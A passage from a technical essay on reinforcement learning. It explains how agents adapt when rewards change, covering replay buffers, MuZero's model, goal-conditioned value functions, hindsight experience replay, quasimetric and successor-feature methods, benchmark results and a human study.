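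The trouble came from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that an agent trains on. When the buffer kept everything, most of the examples near T1 still showed the old reward of 4, and at the end of the second phase DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 there instead of the correct value of 1. When the researchers cleared the buffer between phases and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour, the prediction at T1 became correct, but those elsewhere went wrong. Neural networks often lose what they learned earlier if they train only on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

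A large buffer therefore keeps outdated rewards, while a small one lets the network forget rewards that haven't changed. Wan and colleagues avoided both problems with a simpler agent whose linear model had little overlap between different parts of the environment. This agent adapted almost perfectly on Mountain Car, but a version with neural networks did not adapt as well with any buffer size they tried.

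A year later, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) offered a solution. An ordinary buffer, when full, discards its oldest example. Theirs discards the oldest example in the new example's neighbourhood, once that neighbourhood holds a set number of examples. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience near T1 and leaves the rest of the buffer unchanged.

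At the start, the researchers trained a separate network on experience from random behaviour to decide which states are neighbours. The network gives each state a list of numbers, and training pulls the lists for consecutive states together and pushes the others apart. Two states count as neighbours if the distance between their lists is below a threshold.

With this buffer, a neural-network planner adapted on both Mountain Car and a small grid world with image input. On Mountain Car, it needed about 30,000 stored examples, while the best ordinary buffer failed with 4.5 million. On the grid world, the two largest ordinary buffers produced nearly optimal behaviour at first, but performance declined once the examples from the first phase dropped out.

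PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of experience, so they needed a more complicated version that kept the old sequences but deleted outdated rewards from them. This let the agents keep learning from the transitions, and both then came close to the best possible return in the second phase.

These experiments tested only changes in reward, and only in environments that random behaviour could explore well enough. The arm needed about 25 actions on average to reach a target, and the researchers caution that longer tasks may also require better planning. PlaNet, MuZero and DreamerV2 date from 2018 to 2020, so their failures don't show how a current agent would do on the same test.

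Besides knowing the transitions, an agent in this test has to notice by itself that a reward has changed and remember that T2 still gives a reward of 2. DreamerV2's visible errors were in its reward predictions. An agent given the new reward function as an input would not have to remember any rewards, although it could still forget transitions or plan badly.

### What MuZero's model contains

MuZero's model depends on reward more deeply, because it learns to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices of action, in keeping with the idea of value equivalence, and is never required to predict the next screen or board position. Researchers could not simply apply a new reward function to the model's predicted states, since nothing in the training makes those states correspond to real ones.

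*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines how well MuZero's model predicts returns without any change in reward. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a spacecraft landing task) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They gave each model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the true total.

The models' predictions a few steps ahead were very accurate for the policy that had gathered the training data. Errors grew with the number of steps, in tests of up to ten steps on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five on Breakout. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions on Cart Pole and of four actions on the other two tasks. Errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating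 the better policies that the same agents learned later.

This matters for planning, because an agent can find a better policy only if its model assigns that policy a higher value. MuZero normally searches through possible action sequences guided by a network that predicts likely actions. He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike. They then simulated random actions in the model to estimate the value of the positions the search reached. On Cart Pole the search still worked to some extent, though much less well than with a perfect model. On Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

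The suggestions kept the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model was more accurate. With them, planning improved on the agent's immediate choices on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not on Breakout. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better representation of values and policies. They note that the results may not apply to agents whose models also learn from other training signals, such as reconstructing the image.

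An agent's knowledge can depend on its old reward even if it has a model, because that reward can determine which values the agent updates, which experience it keeps and what its model learns to predict. MuZero's model is least reliable for actions the old reward discouraged, and a new reward usually requires such actions. Letcher and colleagues could recover an accurate model from their robot-arm agent's Q-values, but that agent had trained on four goals instead of a single reward.

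## Can one value function serve many goals?

The nine Q tables from the earlier example, one per target cell, would prepare an agent for any target on the grid. A goal-conditioned value function combines such tables into one function by taking the goal as an additional input. V(s, g) is the value of state s when the target is g, and Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s for that target. A user can then name a new target without retraining the agent. On the grid, V(s, g) is again 10 × 0.9^d for a goal d steps away.

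A table with 405 entries would be enough for a grid this small. Larger worlds have too many states and goals to list, so an agent needs good estimates for goals it has never tried.

### From separate tables to one network

Leslie Kaelbling proposed an early version in *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). The agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, which ends the episode. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) uses this reward and notes that a state's value is then minus the length of the shortest path to the goal. On the grid, the bottom-left corner has a value of −4 when the goal is the top-right corner. These distances depend only on the layout of the world, so storing them is promising.

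Horde, a system that Richard Sutton and colleagues described in 2011, could learn values other than distances. It ran many learners in parallel on one stream of a robot's experience, and each learned a "general value function" for its own reward-like signal, so a new goal needed a new learner. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that Horde doesn't specify where the goals come from or what reward should go with each of them.

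Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the collection of learners with a single function, V(s, g), that can estimate values for new goals. They trained it in two stages. The first stage starts from a table of observed values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and finds a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for every state and every goal. Multiplying a state's embedding by a goal's embedding, entry by entry, and adding the products gives approximately the value in the table. The second stage trains one network to produce embeddings from states and another to produce them from goals, including goals that have no column in the table. The trained function did generalise to goals it had not been trained on.

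On the grid, whether the agent reaches its goal depends on the length of the embeddings. With one number for each state and each goal, the best approximation to the nine-by-nine table has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.87, on values between 6.56 and 10. This approximation gives the centre cell the highest value for every goal, so an agent that always steps to the highest-valued cell within reach would go to the centre and stay there. With three numbers each, the typical error falls to 0.30, and the agent takes a shortest path to every goal.

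For action values, the same idea gives Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a) · φ(g), where f and φ are the two embeddings. In *Bilinear Value Networks*, Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022) argue that this form is too weak for complicated worlds. The goal's embedding is the same wherever the agent is, so f has to account for every wall and detour. Most later methods therefore feed the state, action and goal into one large network. This network can represent more functions, but it may fail on a new combination of state, action and goal even if each appeared in training.

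Hong and colleagues proposed a compromise, Q(s, a, g) = f(s, a) · φ(s, g). They describe f as "what happens next" and φ as "where to go next". In simulation, a network of this form learned faster than the alternatives on at least four of eight tasks with a robot arm and on six of eight with a robot hand. On the rest, it did about as well.

Hong and colleagues also tested goals left out of the initial training. Agents learned to move objects to targets in the left half of the workspace and then trained on targets in the right half, or started with targets near the centre and then trained on targets further out. The split network adapted better than the single large one in every case. If f held only transition knowledge, they could have frozen it and retrained φ alone without loss. The frozen version still beat the single network, but it levelled off well below the version that retrained both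 parts. So the network had only partly separated the two kinds of knowledge. They suggest that it may have had too little data. The split is also ambiguous, since doubling f and halving φ leaves every value unchanged.

### Learning from failed attempts

Rewards for reaching a goal are rare when there are many possible goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and receives −1 until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so the agent is unlikely ever to see a reward other than −1. Better exploration doesn't help much, because there are too many states to visit.

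They treated a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose an agent on the grid starts in the bottom-left corner and its goal is the top-right corner. All its estimates are 0, and the step size is 0.5. It moves right twice, stays in the bottom-right corner for one step, and then the episode ends.

1. The agent stores the three steps with the original goal. It never stood in the top-right corner, so all three rewards are 0 and Q-learning changes nothing.
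2. It stores the same steps again with the bottom-right corner as the goal, and works out the rewards afresh. They are now 0, 0 and 1.
3. It learns from the second copy. If it starts with the last step, the estimate for staying in the bottom-right corner rises to 0.5. The estimate for moving right from the bottom-middle cell then rises to 0.225, and the one for moving right from the bottom-left corner to about 0.10.

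All three estimates are for the bottom-right corner. In a table, the estimates for the top-right corner would still be 0. A neural network uses the same parameters for every goal, so what it learns about one corner can also improve its estimates for the other.

This works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not where those actions lead, so the record of states and actions is valid for any goal. The method needs a learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen for another goal. It also needs a reward function that the program can evaluate for any goal it substitutes.

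On the bit strings, a standard deep Q-learning agent could handle up to 13 bits, and adding hindsight replay raised this to 50. The researchers then trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to push a box, to hit a puck to a target out of reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. The arm received a reward of −1 at every step unless the object was close enough to its target. In their comparisons, hindsight replay was essential to training on these tasks, and it worked better with this simple reward than with a more detailed one meant to guide the arm. Policies trained in simulation also completed the task on a physical robot.

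The arm had some help with the third task, since half of its training episodes began with the box already in its grip. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the arm could learn the task without this help if some of the targets were on the table.

### When luck looks like skill

Hindsight replay can overestimate the value of actions that have random results. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove this with an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there forever. After each jump, the agent relabels the state where it landed as its goal, so the jump always looks like a good way of getting there. In their experiment, the agent learned to choose the jump every time.

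On the grid, a jump from outside the goal cell has a one in nine chance of landing on the goal, so its true value is 0.9 × 10/9 = 1. Walking is worth at least 6.56 from anywhere. A jump replayed with its landing cell as the goal appears to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If four out of five replays use the landing cell as the goal and the rest use a goal picked at random, the estimate settles at 7.4. The agent then jumps whenever the goal is three or more steps away, and gets stuck in the wrong cell eight times out of nine.

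Blier and Ollivier also prove that hindsight replay has no such bias if every action has a fixed result and the agent can reach every goal from every state. This helps explain why the method has succeeded with robot arms, whose movements are close to deterministic.

For worlds with randomness, they propose a different update. It adjusts the parameters θ of a network q in the direction

$$\partial_\theta q(s,a,\varphi(s)) + \partial_\theta q(s,a,g)\left(\gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a',g) - q(s,a,g)\right)$$

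Here φ(s) is the goal that the current state already satisfies, and g is a goal drawn independently of what happened. The first term raises the value of the current state and action for the goal φ(s), so the agent doesn't have to wait for a reward. The second term is an ordinary Q-learning update without a reward. Because g doesn't depend on where a jump landed, the agent counts lucky and unlucky jumps in proportion to how often they occur.

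The network learns values scaled by how often each goal comes up in training, which leaves the ranking of actions for any one goal unchanged. But learning is noisier, and Blier and Ollivier found their methods less efficient than hindsight replay in deterministic worlds. They tested the methods only in toy environments.

### From known goals to a new task

A user may want an agent to do something other than reach one named state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues designed world value functions for agents that face several tasks in the same world. The agent builds its own set of goals from the states in which its episodes have ended. It then learns values for each goal using the task's ordinary reward, except that it gives itself a large penalty if an episode ends in a state other than the goal it was aiming for. Without the penalty, it could collect the task's reward wherever that was easiest and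 would never learn to reach its other goals.

If a new task changes only the reward for ending an episode in each state, the agent can work out the new values without further practice:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s,g) = V_{\text{old}}(s,g) - r_{\text{old}}(g) + r_{\text{new}}(g)$$

Here r(g) is the reward for finishing at g. The difference between the first two terms is the total reward collected on the way to g, which is the same in both tasks. The agent picks the goal with the highest V_new and follows the policy it already has for reaching that goal.

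Suppose each move on the grid gives a reward of −0.1 and the agent can end the episode wherever it likes. In a new task, finishing in the top-left corner gives a reward of 10 and finishing in the bottom-right corner gives 9.9. An agent in the bottom-middle cell is three steps from the top-left corner and one step from the bottom-right. The values are 9.7 and 9.8, so it should go to the bottom-right corner. The agent can estimate the final rewards from examples, as in any other prediction problem, so it doesn't need to be given the new reward function.

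The researchers trained an agent in a four-room maze to reach the middle of either of two rooms. They used the same values to obtain policies for reaching any of the hallways and the bottom of the maze. The agent needed less experience to learn this larger function than to learn an ordinary value function. The researchers suspect that the agent explored better because it aimed at many goals.

The method can weigh how good a destination is against how long it takes to reach, which a value function that takes a single goal as input cannot do. But the proofs assume that each move has a fixed result, and the penalty for each move must stay the same across tasks.

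### Distances and the rewards along the way

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Floyd-Warshall Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward for arriving from the rewards along the way. Their function F(g | s, a) is the total reward the agent collects on its way from s to g if it starts with action a. The agent ignores the bonus for reaching the goal and learns F from the rewards of single steps. It then combines routes using the rule

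$$F(g \mid s,a) \ge F(w \mid s,a) + \max_{a'} F(g \mid w,a')$$

for any state w along the way. In words, the best route from s to g is at least as good as the best route that goes through w. Suppose an agent has once walked from the top-left corner of the grid to the centre, and on another occasion from the centre to the bottom-right corner. At −1 per step, each trip costs 2, so the agent can infer a route between the corners that costs 4, although it has never made that journey.

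In small mazes, their agent earned about twice the median reward of the next best method. After submitting the paper, the researchers learned that Kaelbling had used much the same rule in 1993, with step counts instead of rewards. As in her version, the target can move freely, but F includes the rewards along the path, so the stored values become wrong if the penalty for crossing a particular cell later increases.

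The update also keeps the best route the agent has ever combined from its experience. If wind sometimes blows the agent in a useful direction, a single gust can leave an estimate permanently too high. A lucky jump can cause a similar error with hindsight replay.

Shortest distances obey the triangle inequality: a detour through w can't be shorter than the direct route. They can differ by direction, since a world may contain one-way doors. Such a distance is called a quasimetric, and later methods, known as quasimetric methods, use networks that can only produce distances of this kind. *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* identifies a condition under which the inequality also holds when the agent receives informative rewards at every step.

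Contrastive methods treat the problem as classification. A network takes a state, an action and a candidate goal, and learns to predict whether the candidate came later in the same recording or from elsewhere in the data. States that follow more often get higher scores. Training uses no reward, but the scores reflect how the agent behaved when it made the recordings.

### Long journeys in 2026

Much current work uses OGBench, a set of simulated mazes, puzzles and robot tasks. The agent learns from a fixed collection of recordings, without practice, and must then reach goals it receives only at test time. Some of the maze datasets contain only short trips, which the agent must join to make a long one.

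*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) compares methods for moving a point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid through mazes of three sizes. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Method | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (GCIVL) | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| Quasimetric network (QRL) | 58 | 45 | 22 |
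| Ordinary network with intermediate goals (HIQL) | 87 | 51 | 21 |
| HIQL with values learned over longer steps (OTA) | 89 | 78 | 68 |
| Kang and colleagues' method (LAVL) | 94 | 85 | 85 |

Kang and colleagues argue that networks generalise in the wrong way across states and goals. An ordinary network tends to give similar values to places that are close in a straight line. A state just across a wall from the goal may therefore receive a high value even if it is a long walk away. They describe this as value leaking through the walls.

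To find the cause, they swapped the networks of two methods and left the training procedures unchanged. The leaking method improved with a quasimetric network, while the quasimetric method became unstable with an ordinary network and could no longer estimate the values. This is good evidence that the form of the network matters in mazes, but the quasimetric method almost always failed at handling objects.

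The network in LAVL gives each state and each goal a separate embedding and uses the distance between the two to estimate how far the agent must travel from the state to the goal. This is close to the 2015 factoring, but with a distance in place of a product. The network doesn't force its estimates to be quasimetric. LAVL had the highest success rate on 20 of 22 datasets, but only partly because of this network. The method also sets intermediate goals and discourages abrupt changes in value between neighbouring states. Discouraging these changes raised success in the giant point maze from 35% to 95%. LAVL still has difficulty handling objects, and succeeded only 11% of the time with three cubes.

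Long journeys cause another problem, because the value of a distant goal depends on estimates for nearer ones, and a small error can spread along the whole chain. Always choosing the option with the highest estimated value makes this worse, because it favours overestimates. Park, Oberai and colleagues, in *Transitive RL*, shorten the chain by using the triangle inequality to build the value of a long trip from the values of two shorter ones. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, extend this by repeatedly splitting each recorded trip in half until only single steps remain, then learning the values of the shortest pieces first. A trip of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds of joining, whereas ordinary one-step updates would need a chain of about a thousand. Further updates connect pieces of different recordings to find shorter routes.

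On five of the hardest long tasks in OGBench, this method raised the best average success rate from 55% to 64%. It reached 93% in a giant humanoid maze, but only 18% when Jeon and Lee reversed the order of learning. It scored 100% and 87% on the two puzzle tasks. It did much worse on stacks and rows of cubes, with 37% for four cubes and 5% for eight, while an older method that sets intermediate goals reached 74% and 15%. The cube tasks take fewer steps than the humanoid maze, so length can't be the only difficulty. Like other methods based on the triangle inequality, this one also assumes that moves have fixed results.

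Cubes may be hard partly because knowing roughly how far away a goal is doesn't tell the agent what to do next. To put a cube on a distant target, a gripper must first go to the cube, which may mean moving away from the target. In *Dual Advantage Fields*, Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) compared the directions that an existing method and their own chose for a gripper near a cube. The existing method pointed towards the final target, and theirs pointed towards the cube. Their method learns how each action changes the state's embedding and favours changes that line up with the goal's embedding. It improved the overall results on 20 OGBench tasks.

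### What the goal input separates

A value function that takes a goal as input still depends on a reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as an embedding paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. That function is a reward function. When a user changes the goal input g, the agent switches to another reward within a family that someone fixed before training. The agent can share knowledge that is useful across the family, but there may be no g that selects a reward outside it.

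Suppose the agent now loses 5 for each step it spends in the centre of the grid. It stands in the middle of the left-hand column, and its goal is the middle of the right-hand column. The stored values are 8.1 for moving right and 6.56 for moving up or down, so the agent walks through the centre. With the penalty included, the direct route is worth only 8.1 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.6, less than going round. The agent should therefore go round, but none of the nine possible goals includes avoiding the centre on the way.

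A planner could steer the agent around the danger by setting its goal to the top-left corner, then the top-right corner, then the original target. But the planner would need information about the danger and would have to choose the stops. The goal-conditioned values contain enough information to plan the detour, since the values for all nine targets determine every transition, but the agent can't use that information by changing its goal input once.

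The designer could allow richer goals instead. Colas and colleagues treat a goal as a set of constraints on one or more successive states, which can be as loose as "find a red object or a wooden one". A goal could then include cells to avoid. On the grid, combining each of the nine targets with every possible set of other cells to avoid would make 2,304 goals, and the agent would have to learn them or generalise correctly between them. These goals would still only forbid cells outright, without specifying how much extra walking is worth accepting to avoid one dangerous step.

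*Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, from ICLR Blogposts, shows how to turn any reward function into a single goal. The method adds two states, success and failure, which the agent can never leave. If the reward r is always between 0 and 1, then at each step the agent moves to success with probability (1 − γ)r, moves to failure with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r), and otherwise carries on as before. The policy most likely to end in success is the one that earns the most discounted reward.

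If the right-hand column of the grid is the target, the best chances of success, from left to right, are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, one-tenth of the original values. The goal is now always the same state, but the reward has become part of the transition probabilities. Those probabilities change when the target moves, so the agent's knowledge of the world now depends on its task.

The conversion also made learning harder in practice. In a 48-cell world with a cliff, ordinary Q-learning on the original rewards soon succeeded every time. Given the same amount of data, four goal-reaching methods struggled to match it on the converted problem. Hindsight replay made little difference, because the success state is not one of the ordinary states the agent visits. The results were better in a chain of states where the agent has to swim up a river to find the large reward. On longer rivers, goal-conditioned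 Q-learning matched or beat ordinary Q-learning.

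## Can predictions about the future be stored without a reward?

The goal-conditioned table for the nine-cell grid could not account for a dangerous cell along the way, because each entry records only how soon the agent can reach one target. An agent can instead keep its behaviour fixed and record how much time it expects to spend in every cell. These times don't depend on reward. When someone later supplies a reward function, the agent multiplies each cell's reward by the time it expects to spend there and adds the results.

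Dayan (1993) introduced this record, now called the successor representation, in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. He argued that an agent should generalise between two states according to how similar their successors are.

### A table of future visits

For a fixed policy, let r be the list of rewards in each state, V the list of values, and P the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another in a single step. The expected reward is r now, Pr after one step and P²r after two. With discounting, the values are

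$$V = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots)\, r = M r, \qquad M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. The series adds up to an inverse for the same reason that 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9). The matrix M is the successor representation. Each of its rows belongs to a starting state and gives the discounted number of steps the agent will spend in every state.

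Take a single row of the grid, with three cells, and a policy of always moving right. The two matrices are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 8.1 \\ 0 & 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

An agent that starts in the left cell spends its first step there, which counts as 1. It spends the next step in the middle cell, which counts as 0.9, and all later steps in the right cell, which add up to 8.1.

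One multiplication now gives the values for any reward function. With a reward of 1 in the right cell, the values are 8.1, 9 and 10, as before. If the middle cell also has a reward of -5 per step, the same multiplication gives the left cell its correct value of 3.6, which includes the penalty along the way.

An agent can learn M from experience much as it learns values. The review *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) points out that M satisfies a Bellman equation in which visits take the place of rewards. After each step the agent adjusts a whole row of M instead of a single number, and it doesn't need to see any reward.

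To choose actions, the agent needs the same prediction for each first action. This is the successor measure:

$$M^\pi(s,a,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[s_t = x] \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

In words, it is the expected discounted time that the agent will spend in state x if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The action value is the sum of these times, each multiplied by the reward in x. For an agent that steps left from the right cell and then always moves right, the times are 0, 0.9 and 9.1. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state, which shifts the numbers slightly.)

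Multiplying the times by 1 − γ turns them into probabilities. If every step has a 10% chance of being the last, an agent that starts in the left cell and always moves right has an 81% chance of ending in the right cell. In a world with continuous positions, the successor measure gives the time spent in a region instead of at a single point.

### What a single policy leaves out

The successor measure can handle some changes of reward that the Q-learning agent failed to adapt to. In the earlier version of the Local Change Adaptation test, the left, middle and right columns gave rewards of 2, 0 and 4, and then the 4 dropped to 1. An agent with the successor measure for "always right" only has to replace the 4 with a 1. In the middle cell, moving left then scores 9.09 and moving right scores 9, so the agent switches to moving left without any new experience of the left-hand side.

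The margin is small because the prediction assumes that the agent will go back to moving right after one step. If the left cell gave 1.5 instead of 2, moving left would score 8.64. The agent would keep moving right and earn 9, although it could earn 13.5 by going to the left cell and staying there.

The prediction is no help at all if the only reward is in the left cell and the agent is in the right cell. Whatever it does next, always moving right from then on will never take it to the left cell, so every action scores 0. Storing the successor measure for "always left" as well solves the problem:

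| Action in the right cell | Followed by always right | Followed by always left | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| stay | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| right | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

Carvalho and colleagues write that the successor representation discards information about individual transitions, but on the grid an agent could still work them out. Stepping left from the right cell gives the times 0, 0.9 and 9.1. Subtracting the 1 for the current step leaves 0, 0.9 and 8.1, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0, 1 and 9. That is the middle cell's row of M, so the step must lead to the middle cell.

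As with the nine Q tables, every transition can be worked out from the entries if they are exact, so the zeros don't mean that the agent has lost its knowledge of the world. Evaluating a policy takes one multiplication, but finding a new one may take planning.

### Features and a library of policies

A table of visits to every state is impractical in a large world. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the states with a shorter list of features, φ, such as whether the agent has just picked up a certain kind of object. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

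$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

The weights w define the task. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of the features under a policy, and the action values follow from them:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that values food and water differently as it becomes hungry or thirsty. A factory whose products keep changing in price has a similar problem. In both cases, each action still produces the same results, and only their weights change.

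If each feature stands for one state, successor features are the same as the successor representation. On the nine-cell grid, three features could instead indicate the agent's column. For "always right", the successor features of moving right from any cell in the left column are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Using column features takes 135 numbers instead of the 405 in the full successor measure, but no choice of weights can give the top row a different reward from the other rows.

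Barreto and colleagues note that assuming the reward is a weighted sum of features isn't restrictive in principle, since a feature can be the reward itself. But the designer would have to know that reward before choosing the features. The 2025 paper *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also treats the choice of features as a serious weakness, calling it "the curse of φ". Methods that learn the features first can't guarantee that those features will make ψ easy to estimate, so errors may build up over the two stages.

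To choose actions for a new task, Barreto and colleagues use a rule they call generalised policy improvement. The agent stores the successor features of several policies, π₁ to πₙ, evaluates all of them with the new weights, and takes the action with the highest score under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

The agent repeats this choice at every step, so it can switch between policies. If the stored values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state, and it can do better than any one of them. For example, if both ends of the three-cell row give a reward of 1, always moving right earns 9.1 from the left cell, and always moving left earns 9.1 from the right cell. The combined policy stays at whichever end it starts from and earns 10.

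Barreto and colleagues also bound how far this policy can fall short of the best one. If the stored policies are optimal for tasks with weights w₁ to wₙ, and no estimated value is wrong by more than ε, then

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector. The loss is therefore small if the agent has already solved a very similar task. But with a discount of 0.9 and one feature per cell, the bound is 20 times the distance to the nearest known task. Returns on the grid are at most 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound says nothing unless that distance is below 0.5. Moving the target from one cell to another is a distance of 1.41.

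### Experiments on transfer

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a world of four rooms containing three kinds of object. The agent had to reach a goal region while collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. The rewards changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks in all. At each change, the agent stored its current successor features and began a new set.

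An existing method that reuses old policies earned about twice as much reward as Q-learning, and successor features earned more than twice as much as that method. Agents that had to learn the features from their first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than an agent given features that predicted the reward perfectly. The researchers suggest that the learned features were active in more places, which gave the agent more to learn from.

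In another experiment, a simulated arm had to reach one of 12 targets but trained on only four. As it trained, it also got better at reaching the other eight, although it had learned no policies specifically for them. The features helped because they included the distance to each of the 12 targets. The experiment showed that the agent could combine policies for a new task, but it didn't test whether the agent could handle a task its features left out.

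Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, were more sceptical. They compared an agent using a single set of successor features with a version of Q-learning on a 10 × 10 grid. The successor-feature agent was slower on the first task because it also had to learn a model of the reward. When the start and goal then moved by one cell at a time, it lost much less performance than Q-learning.

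The researchers also rotated the goal through the four corners of the grid. Episodes averaged 34.5 steps with successor features and 99.5 without. However, this result depended on making the agent act almost at random after each change, then slowly reducing the randomness. When they kept the rate of random actions at 30%, the agent learned the first task but failed on the others, reaching the 200-step limit. It succeeded again when a task like the first one came back.

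Lehnert and colleagues explain this with an example in which changing the best action in one state alters the successor features of an earlier state. The three-cell row shows the same effect. If the target moves from the right cell to the middle, the agent should still move right from the left cell but now stop in the middle. Starting from the left cell, the expected visits to the left, middle and right cells change from 1, 0.9 and 8.1 to 1, 9 and 0. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features are unsuitable for transfer between tasks with different best policies, except as a starting point for further learning.

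That conclusion is right for an agent that keeps one set of features and overwrites it. Barreto and colleagues' agent keeps the old sets, and each remains correct for its own policy whatever the new task is. Storing several policies answers much of the criticism, but the agent still needs to have stored something useful for the new task. Suppose it has four policies on the nine-cell grid, one for each direction, and the target is the bottom-left corner. In the top-right corner, every action scores 0 under all four policies, because the agent would have to move left twice and then change direction to move down.

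One solution is to change the weights during the journey. In Carvalho and colleagues' Option Keyboard method, the weights depend on the agent's current state as well as on the task. On the grid, the weights could favour the left column until the agent reaches it, and then the bottom row. The four policies would then be enough, but the agent would have to learn which weights to use in each state.

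### One network for many policies

Another answer is to let a network generalise across policies. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, describe each policy by the weights z of a task for which it is optimal. A network learns ψ(s, a, z), and the value of that policy on a task with weights w is

$$Q(s,a,w,z) = \psi(s,a,z) \cdot w$$

A goal-conditioned value function uses a single input, the goal, to determine both what the agent is trying to do and how to score it. Here those are two separate inputs, so the agent can estimate how well a policy meant for one task would do on another. It can also train on policies it has never followed, because the features recorded at each step are enough to work out the reward for any task.

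Borsa and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a traveller who likes coffee and food. One known place serves the best coffee, with features (1, 0), and another serves the best food, with features (0, 1). Other places offer some of both, but the traveller incurs a small penalty for exploring before visiting them. The agent trains on two tasks, one that rewards only coffee and one that rewards only food.

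For a traveller who wants coffee and food equally, with weights of 0.71 each, the known places are worth 0.71. A place equally good at both has features (0.71, 0.71) and is worth 1, minus the penalty for exploring. The two stored policies never lead there, because even after exploring, one would still go for coffee and the other for food. The agent therefore calculates no gain from exploring. The universal version also learned policies for random mixtures of the two tastes and quickly came close to the best possible result.

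A larger test used a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent saw only images and trained on four tasks, each of which rewarded one kind of object. It was then tested on new combinations of these tasks, some of which penalised certain objects, although it had never received a negative reward in training. Universal successor features did considerably better than ordinary goal-conditioned networks.

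In this test, choosing among the four training policies worked better than using the network's policy for the new task. Adding that policy to the four sometimes made the results worse, particularly when some rewards were negative. This is probably because the network's predictions were less accurate for unfamiliar policies, and the agent would have acted on any overestimate. When the researchers trained the network on a wider range of policies, its policy for the new task did almost as well as the choice among the four. *Robust Successor Features* (2026), for example, still uses universal successor features.

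### Do people store predictions like these?

The devaluation experiments with rats can't distinguish planning from a successor representation, because they change only the value of the food. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Momennejad and colleagues also changed the transitions. Participants learned that one sequence of pictures (1, 3, 5) led to $10 and another (2, 4, 6) led to $1.

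Participants then saw the sequences again, but only from the middle pictures onwards. In one condition the two rewards had swapped places. In the other, the rewards stayed the same but picture 3 now led to picture 6, and picture 4 to picture 5. Either way, picture 2 had become the better starting point. Three kinds of agent would respond differently when asked to choose between pictures 1 and 2:

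| Agent | Rewards swapped | Transitions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | keeps choosing 1 | keeps choosing 1 |
| Successor representation | switches to 2 | keeps choosing 1 |
| Model-based | switches to 2 | switches to 2 |

The agent with a successor representation has stored the prediction that picture 1 leads to picture 5. It can attach a new reward to picture 5, but it won't correct the prediction until it starts from picture 1 again.

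People adapted to both changes, but significantly better when the rewards had swapped. Neither pure planning nor a pure successor representation would produce this pattern, so the researchers proposed that people combine the two.

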